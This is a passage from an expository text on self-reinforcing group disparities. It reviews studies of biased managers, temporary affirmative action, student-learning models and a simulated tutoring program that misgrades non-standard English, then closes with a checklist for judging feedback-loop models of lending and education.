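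Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied a French grocery chain where a computer set new cashiers' shifts, so the same cashier worked under different managers on different days. The data cover 204 cashiers in 34 stores over 4,371 working days. French law forbids asking about ethnicity, so the researchers used names, and 28% of the cashiers had names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin.

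The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words. A manager counts as biased if they sort faster when North African names share a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent" than when French names do. The researchers then compared how minority and majority cashiers' performance changed with the manager's bias.

When the manager was one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by one percentage point relative to majority cashiers', a large effect given the average rate of 1.6%. Minority cashiers also scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, from about 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. The same people performed differently from one day to the next, so a fixed trait of the cashiers can't explain the change.

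Across all shifts, the two groups performed about equally well, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have found nothing wrong. But under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain expected minority cashiers to perform worse and therefore set a higher standard when hiring them, and that biased managers then caused the lower performance the chain expected.

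The mechanism was apparently neglect more than hostility. Minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, but didn't report that these managers disliked them. Coate and Loury's mechanism is different because it works through investment in skills. Glover and colleagues note that they could not have detected an effect on such investment, because a cashier takes the same skills to every shift.

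The researchers also observed only one direction of the loop, from bias to performance. The managers took the test an average of 17 months after the recorded shifts, so the researchers can't fully rule out that earlier experience with minority workers had shaped the managers' bias.

### Hiring after the rules end

A 1965 US executive order required firms with sizable federal contracts to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms regularly gain and lose such contracts, so the rule often applied to a firm only temporarily. Using records from 1978 to 2004, *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) followed 36,030 workplaces that became subject to the rule and later ceased to be, and compared them with workplaces that never had a contract.

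Before the first contract, the black share of employees followed the same trend in both sets of workplaces. Five years after that contract, the share had risen by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 14%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract.

Better incentives for workers are unlikely to be the reason, because the rule changed at individual employers, while workers base their investment on the whole labour market, as in the earlier example of one lenient employer among 100. Miller argues that regulated firms improved how they found and assessed applicants, for instance through job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools, and that these improvements remained useful afterwards. This explanation is closer to the models in which firms learn about a group than to Coate and Loury's.

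Miller also infers that a workplace's racial composition has multiple equilibria, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the effect lasted. If the rule permanently raised the black share of new recruits by two points, and a tenth of employees left each year, turnover alone would raise the black share of all employees by 0.8 points in the first five years and by 0.5 in the next five. A permanent improvement in recruitment could therefore produce a continuing rise even with a single equilibrium. Miller had no data on who was hired and who left, and could not rule out other channels, such as employers revising their beliefs or workers preferring colleagues of their own race.

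The evidence contradicts one alternative explanation, that firms kept hiring more black workers because they expected new contracts. In that case, the effect should have lasted longer at firms that later won one, but it didn't.

The result may not apply to other periods or policies. Miller and Segal found in 2012 that black employment in police forces stopped growing when court-ordered hiring quotas ended, although the earlier gains survived. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) uses a design based on Miller's to study the same executive order with data from 2000 to 2014, and finds no effect on hiring or on any minority group's share of employment. If the order had no effect in that period, the data can't be used to test whether effects last.

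### Group differences in student records

In November 2026, researchers reported a more direct comparison of the two kinds of model. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, fitted models to three sets of student records. Two come from the online learning platforms ASSISTments and Eedi, and the third from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Let $z_t$ be a student's recorded state, which includes the share of recent answers that were correct. The group-aware model is

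$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + a + (G-p_1)(A_G z_t + a_G),$$

where $G$ is 0 or 1 depending on the student's group and $p_1$ is the share of students in group 1. The last term contains everything specific to the groups' dynamics. Setting it to zero gives a model in which two students with the same record always get the same forecast. The table shows the gap in the share of correct answers after 25 steps, in percentage points.

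| Records | Observed gap | Forecast with the group term | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | +5.7 | +6.7 | +0.3 |
| Eedi | −8.5 | −7.9 | −0.7 |

Across the three sets of records, the group term accounted for 91–95% of the gap forecast by the group-aware model. But dropping the term hardly affected the accuracy of forecasts one step ahead, because small differences add up only over many steps.

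Students' first recorded states explain almost none of the gap in these records. This is a serious problem for a modeller who expects to reproduce the gap by starting from those states and applying one equation to everyone.

However, a fitted difference between groups may reflect something missing from the records rather than an inherent difference. For example, one student might answer 80% of questions correctly and another 60%, with neither learning anything over time. The platform has no history for either, so it starts both at 50% and gives each new answer a weight of 10%. After 25 answers, their recorded rates are 78% and 59% on average. Fitting a model to these records gives the students equal starting points and different dynamics, although they differed only in what they already knew. Something similar can happen in the Open University data, where every student's score is 0.5 until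 their first result arrives.

Hounzinhin and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict Eedi students' next answers without using their group as an input. In one test the observed gap was 10.0 points, and the network predicted 6.3 points of it from 25 earlier answers and 8.7 from 50 or 100. Predicting the next answer is easier than forecasting 25 steps ahead, but the improvement suggests that part of what looks like an effect of group membership reflects students' histories.

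The interpretation also depends on how the groups are defined. On Eedi, the groups are pupils who do and don't qualify for financial support, so the group term could reflect their schools or help at home, much as the higher loss rate in the earlier example reflected a missing clinic. For ASSISTments, the groups are schools divided by how well their students did later on. Different dynamics between those groups are unsurprising and are not evidence about demographic groups.

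### Equal learners and a biased grader

A fixed difference can also lie in the system rather than in the people who use it. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (October 2026), Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues simulated 10,000 learners, a fifth of whom write non-standard English. Both groups start with the same distribution of ability. A tutoring program grades each answer, updates its estimate of the learner's ability and chooses the next question to match. The program marks 5% of the smaller group's correct answers as wrong, so it underestimates these learners' ability and gives them questions that are too easy, from which they learn less. After 100 questions their average ability is 0.884 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.922 for the others.

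The model fails the exchange test because the grading error always falls on the same group. This error belongs under measurement noise on the audit list. The 5% figure comes from a small test in which Kamalov and colleagues gave three language models 40 correct answers, each written once in standard English and once with typical second-language errors. One language model rejected two of the second-language versions, and the other two rejected none.

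Kamalov and colleagues also tried groups that really differed. When the smaller group learned 20% more slowly, it gained 0.049 less than the other group under fair grading and 0.088 less under biased grading. Across all the differences in learning speed and starting ability they tried, the bias added between 0.034 and 0.039 to the gap, so the mechanism doesn't require equal groups.

In the same simulations, a group that learned between 10% and 20% more slowly under a fair grader would fall about as far behind as an equally able group under the biased one. A researcher could not tell the two cases apart by looking only at final ability, but could do so by regrading a sample of answers by hand.

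The size of the gap depends heavily on details the researchers had to assume. When they replaced the tutor's simple estimator with a neural network, grading errors of 5% no longer produced a gap in ability, and one appeared only at about 15%. When learners could still learn from badly matched questions at a quarter of the normal speed, the gap shrank from 0.038 to 0.008. The tutor still underestimated the smaller group in both cases, so that finding seems to depend less on those assumptions.

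### Real credit scores with invented dynamics

Lending simulations have the same weakness, but their use of real data makes it easier to miss. Several studies described earlier take each group's scores and repayment rates from American credit records and then add a rule for what happens after a loan. The records supply only the starting state, and the researchers chose the rest, such as how many points a borrower's score gains after repayment or loses after default in Liu and colleagues' model.

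Such choices can determine whether a policy appears to help. If repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying raises that person's score by 7.5 points on average. If defaulting lowers it by 200 points instead, the same loan lowers the score by 7.5 points on average. A fairness rule that led to more such loans would look beneficial in the first simulation and harmful in the second, even though both would start from identical real data.

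The repayment rates are affected by selective labels, and they also compare different people at different scores. Someone whose score rises from 600 to 650 after repaying one loan won't necessarily be as likely to repay as people who were at 650 all along, but a simulation that takes the new chance of repayment from the same curve assumes they will be.

A lender could follow applicants just above and just below its approval threshold for several years and compare their scores, incomes and later defaults. Because these applicants are nearly alike except that only those above the threshold get loans, the comparison would show the effect of a loan near the threshold. It would not show the effect on people far below it, whom a large policy change might also reach.

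### What to ask of a model

A reader who meets a new model of this kind can reasonably ask for the following:

- A list of everything that differs between the groups, with a reason for each item, and the result of the exchange test.
- The origin of every number. If the modeller chose a value, the results should cover a plausible range of others, including those at which the main finding disappears.
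- A rival model with fixed group differences, fitted to the same data, and an event after which the two models predict different things. It is best if the modeller publishes the predictions before seeing what happened.
- Forecasts many rounds ahead. The student models with and without the group term were equally accurate one step ahead and completely different after 25.
- Evidence for every link in the loop, preferably from one setting. The supermarket study supports the step from bias to performance, but a self-confirming belief also needs the step back.
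- True outcomes for at least a random sample of the people whom the system would normally reject.
- A comparison with people or places outside the loop, which the Los Angeles policing trial lacked.
- The length of a round in years.
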